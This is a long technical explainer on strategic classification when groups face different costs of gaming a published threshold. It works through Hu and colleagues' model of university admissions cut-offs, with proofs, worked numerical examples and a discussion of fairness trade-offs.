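# Strategic classification when groups face different manipulation costs

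## A published threshold and candidates who can game it at different costs

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects can see the rule and change their data in response. A standard example is a university that admits every applicant whose test score reaches a published cut-off. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, note that universities in countries including Australia, Brazil and China often judge applicants by a single exam result alone. In the United States, universities consider the SAT, a standardised admissions test, alongside other factors. An industry sells books and courses that train applicants in the format and style of the questions on such tests. Where this training raises a score without making the applicant readier for university, the score becomes a less accurate measure of readiness. Some families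 can also buy the training far more easily than others, and Hu and colleagues built their model to study the effects of that difference.

The learner is the institution that publishes the rule, and a candidate is a person who faces it. Her features are the measurements the learner sees, such as her score. Manipulation is a costly change to her features that doesn't change her true qualification. (The basic model leaves out preparation that teaches people something.) A false positive occurs when the learner accepts an unqualified candidate, and a false negative when it rejects a qualified one. Qualified people manipulate too. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, point out that creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to improve their credit scores.

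The learner moves first, by committing to a rule and publishing it. Each candidate then reads the rule and decides whether to manipulate, and how far. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves knowing that a follower will see the move and choose the best reply. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, consider keeping the rule secret a fragile defence, because rules leak, outsiders can often infer them from past decisions, and regulation sometimes requires disclosure.

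Committing to a rule in advance also leads to a different rule than correcting it afterwards. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a designer who sets an award in proportion to a score, when people differ in how readily they game it. In the paper's illustration, a designer who ignores gaming raises the award by 1 for each point of score. One who keeps re-estimating the rule on the gamed data until it stops changing might end up at 0.7. The most accurate rule a designer can commit to in advance is lower still, at perhaps 0.6, because a smaller award per point gives people less reason to game and keeps their scores more informative.

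### One cost for everyone

Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that an applicant is qualified if her original score is at least the true threshold, τ = 0.6. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, and each increase of 0.1 in her score costs her 0.5. Nobody will then raise her score by more than 0.2, since a larger increase would cost more than acceptance is worth.

If the university publishes 0.6 as its cut-off, everyone with an original score of 0.4 or more gets in, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 are false positives. If it publishes 0.8, raising a score to the cut-off is worthwhile only for applicants who started at 0.6 or above. (An applicant at exactly 0.6 breaks even; Hu and colleagues assume in their proofs that she raises her score.) Every decision is now correct, although applicants between 0.6 and 0.8 have to raise their scores to get a place they already deserved.

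Hardt and colleagues proved a much more general version of this. Their example is a school that has noticed how well children from homes with many books do, and that therefore wants to use the number of books in admissions. Parents can respond by filling an attic with unread ones. Going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra 50 cost. In a separable cost function, as they define it, the price of a move is the gap between a value attached to the new features y and a value attached to the old features x:

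c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

With costs of this form, the learner loses nothing by using a simple cut-off. A candidate who wants acceptance considers moving to the accepted set of features with the lowest c₂. She moves if her c₁(x) is not too far below that c₂, and the limit is 2 in this version of the game because the outcomes are −1 and +1. Two rules with the same lowest accepted c₂ therefore accept exactly the same people, and one of those rules is a threshold on c₂.

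That reduces the learner's problem to choosing one number. Using a sample of candidates whose true qualification the learner knows, the algorithm counts the errors that would result for each possible cut-off s if everyone with c₁(x) above s − 2 got in. The learner publishes the cut-off with the fewest errors. With high probability, given enough examples, that cut-off's accuracy will be within any chosen margin of the best that any rule can achieve against candidates who respond to it.

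Even the learner's best cut-off can misclassify some candidates. It makes no errors in the university example because cost and qualification rise along the same scale and the scale has room above τ. If the true threshold were 0.9, the university would need a cut-off of 1.1, which is above the top of the scale. In the school example, a gifted child from a home with few books looks the same to the learner as any other child from such a home, so no cut-off can separate them.

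Separability is a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes it for making the move between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. This is harmless for a single test score, since anyone can do worse on purpose. It is less plausible with several features, where it implies that of two applicants with different mixtures of grades and activities, at least one could take on the other's record at no cost. Hardt and colleagues showed that when costs need not be separable, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This holds even if the learner knows everyone's true qualification. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses their game as the basic definition of strategic classification, and repeats that finding the global optimum is intractable.

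Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to changing each of 15 features. For example, a spammer who removes a web link loses revenue, while adding words is easy. They then simulated spammers responding to the classifier under a different cost function from the one the algorithm assumed. Their method still beat a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, even when the spammers gamed only a little. Because the gaming was simulated, the experiment is good evidence that the method still works when the assumed cost function is wrong, but it doesn't show how actual spammers behave.

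### When the price of a signal differs between people

Economists had asked long before what a costly signal reveals when some people pay less for it than others. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) described employers who cannot observe productivity before hiring and so set wages by education, which in his example adds nothing to productivity. Education can still sort workers if it costs the productive ones less. In the example, a worker who is worth 1 to the employer pays y for y units of education, and a worker who is worth 2 pays y/2. Suppose the employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The first worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he gets no education. The second spends 0.75 to gain 1, and the employer can tell the two apart perfectly. Spence mentions costs that differ between visible groups, rather than with productivity,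 only in a footnote and in his closing list of open questions. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gave each person two separate traits: a natural action, what she would do with nobody to impress, and a gaming ability, which sets how cheaply she can push that action up. A high score can then come from either trait, and as the stakes rise, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. This pattern does not always hold in practice. In the Brazilian natural experiment of *Stakes and Signals*, higher stakes widened the score gap between richer and poorer students, yet the scores became more informative about how students would do at college.

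### The game with two groups

Hu and colleagues took the game of Hardt and colleagues and let the cost of manipulation depend on the candidate's group. Groups A and B make up shares p_A and p_B of the population, and each has its own distribution of original scores. With a single feature, the score lies between 0 and 1. (The full model allows several features, each on that scale.) A member of group m who raises her score from x to y pays c_m(y) − c_m(x), where the function c_m rises with the score. The central assumption is the cost condition:

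c_A(y) − c_A(x) ≤ c_B(y) − c_B(x), for every x and every y ≥ x

No rise in score costs a member of A more than the same rise costs a member of B, so A is the lower-cost group and B is the higher-cost group. This condition must hold along the whole scale. The model would not apply if tutoring made the rise from 0.3 to 0.5 cheaper for A, but the rise from 0.8 to 0.9 was cheaper for B.

Every candidate values acceptance at 1, so her payoff is 1 minus her manipulation cost if she is accepted, and the negative of that cost if she is rejected. She therefore manipulates only when the learner would otherwise reject her and reaching the threshold costs at most 1.

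Each group has its own true threshold, τ_A or τ_B, and the model assumes that τ_B ≤ τ_A. If τ_B is lower, some original scores qualify a member of B but not a member of A. Hu and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of the SAT, citing work by David Card and Jesse Rothstein on racial segregation and test scores to argue that scores are skewed by race even before anyone buys preparation. They say they do not endorse the view that groups differ fundamentally in ability. But a gap in scores justifies a lower τ_B only if the test understates how well prepared the members of B are, a step their argument leaves out. Any part of the gap that reflects worse schooling, and so a real difference in preparation at age 18, gives no reason to set τ_B below τ_A.

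The learner wants to classify people correctly by their original scores, though it sees only the scores they present. It pays a penalty C_FP for each false positive and C_FN for each false negative, and chooses its rule to make the expected total as small as possible:

C_FP × (share of all candidates who are unqualified and get in) + C_FN × (share of all candidates who are qualified and do not)

A university will have a high C_FP if it is especially worried about admitting students who will fail, and a high C_FN if it is especially worried about missing talented ones. If the two penalties are equal, the learner minimises the number of errors. The sum doesn't include candidates' manipulation costs, so a learner that minimises it has no reason of its own to keep those costs low.

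Both sides know the cost functions, the distributions of original scores and the true thresholds, though few real institutions know this much. Hu and colleagues assume it to isolate the effect of unequal costs, since the learner's errors then can't come from poor estimates. They say that the overall results also hold for a learner that has to work from a sample without knowing the true thresholds, but they don't claim this for a learner that is mistaken about the costs.

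The last assumption is that the learner must publish one rule for both groups. The reason is partly legal, since institutions can rarely apply openly different standards to people based on a protected characteristic such as race. This assumption stops the result of Hardt and colleagues from carrying over. In the university example, the true threshold of 0.6 now applies to everyone, and raising a score by 0.1 costs 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B. Members of A will raise their scores by up to 0.2 and members of B by up to 0.1. An applicant who presents a score of 0.8 may have started as low as 0.6 if she belongs to A, but no lower than 0.7 if she belongs to B. To offset manipulation, the university would have to add 0.2 to its cut-off for A and 0.1 for B, but it can publish only one cut-off.

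### What the cost of manipulation includes

The word "cost" suggests a tutor's fee, but the model covers a good deal more. Hu and colleagues derive it from the choice that a candidate faces. Let v be the value she places on an outcome and u the weight that an outlay has for her. She will manipulate as long as

v(rejection) ≤ v(acceptance) − u(outlay)

which means that there is a largest outlay, k, that she is willing to make. Dividing every outlay by k gives the version of the game in which acceptance is worth 1. Two candidates can therefore face the same price list and still have different costs in the model's sense. Suppose that a preparation course costs $1,000. A family that would spend up to $5,000 on a university place faces a cost of 0.2. A family that would stop at $2,000, because each dollar has to come out of rent or food, faces a cost of 0.5.

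The groups may differ in the price they face, in how heavily a given expense weighs on them, or in how much they value the outcome. Hu and colleagues argue that, all else equal, the same expense weighs more on the disadvantaged group, which gives the cost condition. But a degree might change a poor applicant's life more than a rich one's, and a higher value of acceptance raises k and so lowers her cost in the model. Poverty therefore establishes the cost condition only if the extra burden of paying outweighs any extra value of the place.

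Much of the cost is non-monetary. Spence counted time and psychic strain among the costs of a signal, and Hu and colleagues name time, information and social access as barriers in many high-stakes settings. Even if a course is free, an applicant has to know that preparation helps, find a good course, and have free evenings to take it. In 2015 the College Board, which runs the SAT, and the online teaching organisation Khan Academy began to offer free preparation courses as an alternative to expensive tutoring. According to Chalkbeat's *The College Board says it’s tried to reduce inequity in college admissions* (2019), there was no evidence four years later that the partnership had helped to close racial or economic gaps in scores. We would expect this if the fee were only a small part of the cost, but free courses may also be worse than private tutors, and much of the gap has causes that test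 preparation can't address.

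## How unequal costs create an interval of errors

Suppose each increase of 0.1 in an applicant's score costs 0.3 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The cost functions are c_A(x) = 3x and c_B(x) = 4x, which Hu and colleagues also use in their examples. Since acceptance is worth 1, members of A will raise their scores by up to 1/3 and members of B by up to 1/4. In both groups, an applicant is qualified if her original score is at least 0.4.

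If the university publishes a cut-off of 0.70, members of A can reach it with an original score of at least 0.367, while members of B need at least 0.45. If an applicant from each group has the same original score between those two numbers, they are equally qualified, but the university accepts the member of A and rejects the member of B, so it must be wrong about one of them.

The interval of errors runs from an original score of 0.367 to 0.45. A different cut-off would shift the interval but wouldn't close it unless the university accepted or rejected everybody. The university formally treats the groups identically, since everyone needs a 0.70. The 2026 paper *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* cites Hu and colleagues' model as showing how institutional inequalities can lead to disparate impacts even when a classifier is formally group-blind.

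### Three original scores in each group

The table follows six applicants who face the cut-off of 0.70.

| Original score | Qualified? | Cost of reaching 0.70 in A | Result in A | Cost of reaching 0.70 in B | Result in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | No | 0.96 | Gets in (false positive) | 1.28 | Stays out (correct) |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0.84 | Gets in (correct) | 1.12 | Stays out (false negative) |
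| 0.46 | Yes | 0.72 | Gets in (correct) | 0.96 | Gets in (correct) |

At 0.38, neither applicant is qualified. The applicant from A needs another 0.32, which costs her 0.96, so she raises her score and gains 0.04 overall. The same increase would cost the applicant from B 1.28, more than the place is worth to her, so she doesn't raise her score. At 0.42, both are qualified, but raising the score is worthwhile only for the applicant from A. At 0.46, both get in, but the qualified applicant from B incurs a cost of 0.96, the same as the unqualified applicant from A did at 0.38.

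The true threshold of 0.4 separates two kinds of error in the interval. Below it, the university wrongly accepts members of A, and from 0.4 up to 0.45 it wrongly rejects members of B. This cut-off produces no false negatives in A and no false positives in B.

### Effective and group-optimal thresholds

The same reasoning works for cost functions that are not straight lines, as long as they are continuous and rise with the score. A member of group m with original score x will raise it to the published threshold σ if

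c_m(σ) − c_m(x) ≤ 1

Her original score must therefore satisfy c_m(x) ≥ c_m(σ) − 1. The lowest score that does so is the group's effective threshold:

ℓ_m(σ) = c_m⁻¹(c_m(σ) − 1)

Here c_m⁻¹ is the inverse of the cost function, which turns a cost back into the score that has that cost. If the cut-off is so low that even someone with a score of 0 can afford to reach it, the effective threshold is 0. (In the appendix to Hu and colleagues' paper, this formula has +1 where it should have −1. The definition in their main text is correct.)

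The learner can also work in the other direction. It starts from the true threshold τ_m and looks for the highest score that a candidate who is only just qualified can afford:

σ_m = c_m⁻¹(c_m(τ_m) + 1)

This is the group-optimal threshold. If the learner publishes it, a candidate who started at τ_m can just reach it, and anyone who started lower would face a cost above 1. The group's effective threshold then equals its true threshold, so the learner makes no errors in that group. In the example, σ_A = 0.4 + 0.333 = 0.733 and σ_B = 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. The university could classify either group perfectly if only that group applied.

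Both numbers have to lie on the scale. With the running example's costs, A has a group-optimal threshold only if the true threshold is at most 0.667. Hu and colleagues assume that both numbers fit. If they don't, a learner with a high enough penalty for false positives might reject everybody, including the qualified members of A.

### Which cut-offs the learner can rule out

Proposition 1 in Hu and colleagues' paper narrows the learner's choice to the cut-offs from σ_B to σ_A. The first step is to show that σ_B is never the higher of the two. If σ_B is at or below τ_A, this is immediate, because σ_A is always above τ_A. If σ_B is above τ_A, consider a member of A who starts at τ_A and wants to reach σ_B. Her cost satisfies

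c_A(σ_B) − c_A(τ_A) ≤ c_B(σ_B) − c_B(τ_A) ≤ c_B(σ_B) − c_B(τ_B) = 1

The left inequality is the cost condition, under which the same rise in score costs a member of A no more than it costs a member of B. The right inequality holds because τ_B ≤ τ_A, so the rise to σ_B from τ_B is at least as long as the rise from τ_A. The total on the far right is 1 by the definition of σ_B. A member of A who starts at τ_A can therefore reach σ_B at a cost of at most 1. Since σ_A is the highest score she can reach at a cost of at most 1, σ_B ≤ σ_A.

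At this point, the published proof compares the slopes of the two cost functions only at τ_A. That isn't enough, because B's costs could be steeper there and flatter higher on the scale. The conclusion is still right, because the cost condition applies along the whole scale and rules this out.

Suppose the learner publishes a cut-off below σ_B, such as 0.60 in the example. Members of A get in with original scores of 0.267 or more and members of B with 0.35 or more, so both groups have false positives. If the learner raises the cut-off to 0.65, the effective threshold rises to 0.317 for A and 0.4 for B. This removes all the false positives in B and some of those in A. No qualified candidate loses her place, because anyone who starts at 0.4 or above can still reach 0.65. A cut-off of 0.65 is therefore at least as good as 0.60, whatever penalties the learner attaches to the two kinds of error.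 It is strictly better if false positives carry any penalty and some candidates have original scores in the ranges where the decision changes.

A cut-off above σ_A, by contrast, is too high for both groups. At 0.80, the learner accepts members of A only from 0.467 and members of B only from 0.55, so it rejects qualified people in both. Lowering the cut-off to 0.733 reduces the effective threshold to 0.4 for A and 0.483 for B. This removes all the false negatives in A and some of those in B, without accepting anyone unqualified.

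Between 0.65 and 0.733, raising the cut-off keeps out more unqualified members of A but also shuts out more qualified members of B. A learner minimizing only false positives would choose 0.733, and one minimizing only false negatives would choose 0.65. Every cut-off in the range is therefore undominated, provided that there are candidates at all the original scores where changing the cut-off would alter the decision.

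### What the remaining errors cost the learner

Proposition 2 describes the errors that remain when σ lies in this range. Because σ is no higher than σ_A, A's effective threshold is no higher than τ_A, and every qualified member of A gets in. Because σ is no lower than σ_B, B's effective threshold is no lower than τ_B, and no unqualified member of B gets in. Only false positives in A and false negatives in B are left, and the learner's cost is

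C(σ) = C_FN × p_B × P_B[τ_B ≤ x < ℓ_B(σ)] + C_FP × p_A × P_A[ℓ_A(σ) ≤ x < τ_A]

The term with C_FN covers members of B who are qualified but started too low to reach the cut-off, and P_B[...] is the fraction of group B they make up. The term with C_FP covers members of A who are unqualified but started close enough to reach the cut-off. There are no false positives at σ_A and no false negatives at σ_B. A single threshold can eliminate both only if the two group-optimal thresholds are equal.

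For example, suppose that 3,000 people apply from each group and that original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a cut-off of 0.65, the university wrongly accepts 250 members of A and makes no errors in B. At 0.70, it wrongly accepts 100 members of A and wrongly rejects 150 members of B. At 0.733, it makes no errors in A and wrongly rejects 250 members of B. All three cut-offs produce 250 errors in total but divide them differently between the groups.

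The constant total comes from the straight-line costs. With a cut-off of σ, the length of the interval is

ℓ_B(σ) − ℓ_A(σ) = (σ − 1/4) − (σ − 1/3) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 0.083

and σ drops out. With curved cost functions, the length depends on where the cut-off is, which gives the learner a reason to prefer one part of the range to another even if it penalises both kinds of error equally.

The width of the interval is the difference between how far each group can climb, so it grows with the stakes even when the ratio between the groups' costs stays the same. Suppose a place becomes 50% more valuable to everyone. Costs in the model are relative to the value of acceptance, so they fall to 2x for A and 2.67x for B. Members of A will then climb by up to 0.5 and those of B by up to 0.375, and the interval widens from 0.083 to 0.125. This fits the prediction about higher stakes that Frankel and Kartik make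 in *Muddled Information*.

Cost differences matter only on the part of the scale that candidates near the true threshold have to climb. If tutoring were cheaper for A up to a score of 0.4, but every increase above 0.4 cost both groups the same, then σ_A and σ_B would be equal and one cut-off would classify everyone correctly. With a single true threshold, the errors appear only if the costs differ somewhere between that threshold and the cut-off, although Hu and colleagues say in their abstract that the errors appear whenever one group's costs are higher.

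### When the groups have different true thresholds

So far, both groups have had a true threshold of 0.4, but the model also allows B's to be lower. If τ_B is 0.3 and everything else is unchanged, the group-optimal threshold for B falls to 0.55 while A's stays at 0.733, so the range of undominated cut-offs becomes more than twice as wide.

At a cut-off of 0.70, the university still admits members of A from 0.367 and members of B from 0.45, because effective thresholds depend on costs and not on who is qualified. The false positives in A still run from 0.367 to 0.4, but the false negatives in B now run from 0.3 to 0.45. These ranges have lengths of 0.033 and 0.15, for a total of 0.183. With 3,000 evenly spread applicants from each group, the university makes 550 errors, compared with 250 when the true threshold was the same for both.

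The ranges also overlap, which could not happen with a single true threshold. At an original score of 0.38, the university now accepts an unqualified member of A and rejects a qualified member of B. It rejects everyone with an original score between 0.3 and 0.367, which is right for A but wrong for B. The errors for B in this range lie outside the interval between the two effective thresholds.

Unequal manipulation costs account for less than half of the combined length of the error intervals. Even if nobody could manipulate, a single cut-off on original scores would have to fall somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4. It would exclude qualified members of B who score below it and admit unqualified members of A who score above it. These errors have a combined length of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and unequal costs add the remaining 0.083.

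Hu and colleagues work through these numbers in their appendix, using a cut-off of 0.64 to balance the two kinds of error. They report a total penalty for the learner of 0.183 with manipulation and 0.1 without it, but these figures are only the combined lengths of the error ranges. The formula for C(σ) also multiplies each range by its group's share of the population, which is one half in their example, so strictly the penalties are 0.092 and 0.05. Halving both figures does not change the comparison.

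### Why better data does not remove the errors

These errors arise because the learner doesn't know where a particular candidate started, even though it knows everything about the two groups. They therefore don't suggest, as classification errors usually do, that the learner needs more examples or better estimates. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) points out that a learner generally can't work out a candidate's starting point even if it knows her costs, the features she presents and whether she is truly qualified. All candidates who manipulate stop at the cut-off, because going further would increase their costs and gain them nothing.

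With a single cost function this ignorance is harmless, because one cut-off can offset everyone's manipulation. With two cost functions, no single cut-off can. Frankel and Kartik show the problem in one line in their model of manipulable data, where a person's score is

x = η + mβγ

In this formula, η is the score she would have without gaming, β is how strongly the decision depends on the score, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and γ is her gaming ability. If γ were the same for everyone, a designer who knew it could subtract mβγ and recover η exactly. When γ varies between people, the same x can come from different values of η. In the university's case, a score of 0.70 may come from a member of A who raised an original 0.38 by 0.32, or from a member of B who raised an original 0.46 by 0.24.

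A more elaborate rule than a cut-off would not help either. With a cut-off of 0.70, the university rejects the qualified member of B who started at 0.42. She can reach any score from 0.42 to 0.67, so a rule that accepts her must accept some score in that range. An unqualified member of A who started at 0.38 can reach any score from 0.38 to 0.713, so he can present that accepted score too.

The same argument gives a minimum for the number of errors. Each member of B whose original score is between 0.4 and 0.483 can be paired with a member of A who started 0.083 lower. The member of B is qualified and the member of A is not, but the member of A can reach every score that the member of B can. The university must therefore wrongly reject the member of B or wrongly accept the member of A. With 3,000 evenly spread applicants in each group, there are 250 such pairs, so no rule that gives a definite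 yes or no to each score can make fewer than 250 errors. The cut-offs from 0.65 to 0.733 achieve that minimum.

This argument assumes, as Hu and colleagues do, that candidates only raise their scores. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, let candidates lower them at no cost. Any deterministic yes-or-no rule then accepts the same people as some cut-off. Hardt and colleagues found this for a single cost function, and it remains true with two groups because lowering a score is free for both.

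The university may even be able to identify its mistakes afterwards. At a cut-off of 0.70, every member of A who started between 0.40 and 0.45 has moved up to the cut-off, so the only applicants who still present scores in that range are members of B, all of whom are qualified. But those scores are informative only because the university has committed itself to not using them. If it announced in advance that it would accept scores between 0.40 and 0.45, members of A who started as low as 0.067 would raise their scores to 0.40, as would members of B who started as low as 0.15.

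Learning by trial and error has the same limit. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, study a learner that doesn't know how far each candidate can manipulate and adjusts its classifier as candidates arrive. In their most favourable setting, the learner sees each candidate's original features before it chooses a classifier, and her manipulated features afterwards. If each candidate can move any distance up to a personal maximum, their algorithm can discard half of the remaining classifiers after every mistake. However, they assume that at least one classifier never makes a mistake. Every classifier of the university's scores makes some mistakes, so their result would not apply to the university.

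Adding more features doesn't generally solve the problem if candidates can manipulate those as well. Hu and colleagues extend their result to several features with linear costs. A candidate then raises whichever feature moves her furthest toward acceptance per unit of cost, and every undominated rule again produces only false positives in A and false negatives in B. The exception is when one rule classifies everyone correctly. This could happen if the least costly way to move toward acceptance was the same for both groups and cost them the same, for instance if everyone rewrote an application essay and found it equally hard.

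Different kinds of information would help the university more than extra data of the same kind. If it could use group membership, it could publish cutoffs of 0.733 for A and 0.65 for B and make no errors, but the model excludes separate rules. It could also use a measurement that applicants cannot alter. Scores from before the university announced its rule would work for one year's applicants, but later applicants would know the rule when they took the test.

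## Which threshold a cost-minimising learner chooses

In the running example, every cut-off from 0.65 to 0.733 gives the university 250 errors, so a university that only counts errors has no reason to prefer one to another. The tie depends on the numbers chosen, and it usually disappears if the groups differ in size, one kind of error carries a higher penalty, scores bunch in some part of the scale, or the cost functions curve. The learner then publishes the cut-off with the smallest C(σ).

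### The effect of a slightly higher cut-off

Suppose the learner has published a cut-off between σ_B and σ_A and now raises it a little. The people who could only just reach the old cut-off drop out. Those in A are all unqualified, so the learner gains by excluding them, but those in B are all qualified, so it loses by excluding them.

How many drop out depends partly on how fast the effective threshold moves. A candidate at the effective threshold spends exactly 1 to reach the cut-off, so

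c_m(ℓ_m(σ)) = c_m(σ) − 1

Differentiating both sides with respect to σ gives c_m'(ℓ_m(σ)) × ℓ_m'(σ) = c_m'(σ), and therefore

ℓ_m'(σ) = c_m'(σ) / c_m'(ℓ_m(σ))

Here c_m'(x) is the marginal cost of raising a score at x. Raising the cut-off makes it more costly to reach from any given starting score, so a candidate who can spend at most 1 has to start from a score high enough to save the added cost. If the marginal cost is twice as high at the cut-off as at the effective threshold, raising the cut-off by 0.01 raises the effective threshold by about 0.02.

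The other factor is how many people have original scores at that point. Let f_m(x) be the density of group m's original scores, meaning the share of the group per unit of score around x. The slope of the learner's cost is then

C'(σ) = C_FN × p_B × f_B(ℓ_B(σ)) × ℓ_B'(σ) − C_FP × p_A × f_A(ℓ_A(σ)) × ℓ_A'(σ)

The left-hand term is the penalty for members of B whom the learner newly rejects, and the right-hand term is the penalty it avoids by no longer wrongly accepting members of A. If the slope is positive everywhere between σ_B and σ_A, the learner chooses σ_B, and if it is negative everywhere, the learner chooses σ_A. A cut-off strictly between them can be best only if the two terms are equal there, which is the first-order condition.

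This applies a familiar classification rule to the people at the margin. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) states the rule for medical screening, where a patient should be treated as ill if the probability of illness is at least C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one third. For the university, the relevant probability is that an applicant who can only just reach the cut-off is qualified, which equals the share of such applicants who belong to B. With equal penalties for the two errors, the university should lower its cut-off when more than half of these applicants belong to B and raise it when fewer than half do.

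### How curved costs break the tie

Hu and colleagues solve the learner's problem completely in one special case (Proposition 3). Original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, the groups are equally large, and the two penalties are equal. The cost functions are proportional, with c_A(x) = q × c_B(x) for some q between 0 and 1, so A's cost is the same fraction of B's everywhere on the scale.

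Group shares, densities and penalties then have no effect on the choice, and the learner simply wants the shortest interval of errors, ℓ_B(σ) − ℓ_A(σ). (If τ_B is below τ_A, the combined length of the error ranges is greater by τ_A − τ_B, but this is the same for every cut-off in the range.) The length changes with the cut-off at the rate

ℓ_B'(σ) − ℓ_A'(σ) = c_B'(σ) × [1/c_B'(ℓ_B(σ)) − 1/c_B'(ℓ_A(σ))]

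The factor q cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of A's term. Members of A can raise their scores further, so ℓ_A(σ) is lower than ℓ_B(σ). The sign of the bracket therefore depends only on whether extra score costs more at the lower point or the higher one.

If the cost functions are strictly concave, the marginal cost of raising a score falls as the score rises. This makes c_B' larger at ℓ_A(σ) than at ℓ_B(σ), so the bracket is positive, the interval grows as the cut-off rises, and the learner chooses σ_B. If the cost functions are strictly convex, the marginal cost rises with the score, so the interval shrinks as the cut-off rises and the learner chooses σ_A. If they are linear, the bracket is zero and the learner is indifferent.

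The table checks this for three pairs of cost functions, all with a true threshold of 0.4.

| Cost in A and in B | σ_B | Error length at σ_B | σ_A | Error length at σ_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8√x and 12√x (concave) | 0.512 | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.054 |
| 3x and 4x (linear) | 0.650 | 0.083 | 0.733 | 0.083 |
| 4x² and 6x² (convex) | 0.572 | 0.123 | 0.640 | 0.093 |

With 3,000 applicants in each group and concave costs, the learner wrongly accepts 153 members of A at σ_B and would wrongly reject 163 members of B at σ_A, so it chooses σ_B by a margin of only ten errors. With convex costs, it chooses σ_A by a much wider margin of 89 errors, because it wrongly rejects 280 members of B at σ_A and would wrongly accept 369 members of A at σ_B.

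Convex costs seem more plausible for an admissions test. An applicant with a middling score can pick up easy points by learning the format, while one near the top has to work harder for each extra point. If costs are convex and the other assumptions hold, a university that minimises errors will err only by rejecting qualified members of B. Costs could still be concave if people who already score well learn test-taking tricks much faster than others.

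The tie breaks only if costs are convex in position on the scale, so that points are harder to gain at the top than at the bottom, whoever is gaining them. Diminishing returns to each applicant's own preparation, which make costs convex in the length of the climb, don't break it. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) studies an agency that offers a credit-building programme to applicants it expects to benefit, when applicants can alter their credit records. The cost of altering a record rises with the square of the distance moved, so each further step costs more than the last, but Bong proves that every member of a group has the same maximum climb, wherever she starts. If d is the distance climbed, costs of 9d² in A and 16d² in B allow climbs of up to 1/3 and 1/4, exactly as 3x and 4x do, and the university would again be indifferent.

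Proposition 3 also needs a condition that Hu and colleagues leave out. Their proof ignores that an effective threshold can't fall below 0. Suppose the costs are 2x² for A and 4x² for B, and the true threshold is 0.2. Because the costs are convex, the proposition predicts that the learner chooses σ_A, which is 0.735. At that cut-off the learner wrongly rejects every member of B from 0.2 to 0.539. If it publishes σ_B instead, which is also 0.539, everyone in A can reach it, and the learner wrongly accepts members of A from 0 to 0.2. The error length is 0.339 at σ_A and 0.2 at σ_B, and every cut-off between σ_B and σ_A is also worse than σ_B. The proposition holds as stated if A's effective threshold at σ_B is above 0, as it is in all three rows of the table.

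The assumption of proportional costs also matters. Suppose that A's cost is 3x and B's is 3x + 2x², so that the two groups' costs are almost the same at the bottom of the scale and the gap widens further up. The learner chooses σ_B, even though B's costs are convex and A's are linear. The error length is 0.133 at σ_B = 0.6 and 0.154 at σ_A = 0.733. The error is larger at σ_A because that threshold is higher up the scale, where B's disadvantage is greater. Predicting the learner's choice therefore requires knowing how the gap in costs changes along the scale as well as how each group's costs curve.

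### The larger group gets the accurate cut-off

Proposition 3 assumes equally large groups. The effect of unequal sizes follows from the slope of C(σ), although Hu and colleagues do not work it out. With the running example's straight-line costs and evenly spread scores, both densities are 1 and both effective thresholds move one for one with the cut-off, so that

C'(σ) = C_FN × p_B − C_FP × p_A

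The learner's cost changes at a constant rate as the cut-off rises from 0.65 to 0.733. Unless that rate is zero, the learner minimises its cost by choosing one of those two cut-offs.

Suppose that 4,800 of 6,000 applicants belong to A and 1,200 to B, and that the penalties are equal. With a threshold of 0.733, the university makes 100 errors, or 1.7% of its decisions. With a threshold of 0.65, it makes 400, or 6.7%. It therefore publishes 0.733. All 100 errors are rejections of qualified members of B, so about one in seven of B's 720 qualified applicants loses a place, while no qualified member of A does. This disparity is hard to see in the overall error rate because so few applicants belong to B.

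If B made up 80% of applicants instead, the university would publish a cut-off of 0.65, and all its errors would be undeserved acceptances in A. Either way, the larger group gets the cut-off that suits it. Braverman and Garg found a similar pattern in an example with bell-shaped scores, where the most accurate cut-off serves the minority worse whether its costs are higher or lower than the majority's.

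Even a very small difference in size has the same effect. If A makes up 51% of the 6,000 applicants, the university can either reject 245 qualified members of B or accept 255 unqualified members of A. A university that minimises errors will reject the 245, even though it could accept every qualified applicant by making only ten more errors.

Group size has this influence because the overall error rate is an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by their shares of the population. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, propose minimising the higher of the group error rates instead. In the running example, the error rate is 0.733 − σ in A and σ − 0.65 in B. The higher of the two is lowest at a cut-off of 0.692, where both are 4.2%, regardless of the groups' sizes. With 4,800 applicants from A and 1,200 from B, the university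 would wrongly reject 50 members of B instead of 100, but it would also wrongly accept 200 members of A, so its total would rise from 100 errors to 250.

### Penalties that reverse the choice

A learner that minds false negatives more than false positives may choose σ_B even if B is the smaller group. With straight-line costs and evenly spread scores, it does so when

C_FN / C_FP > p_A / p_B

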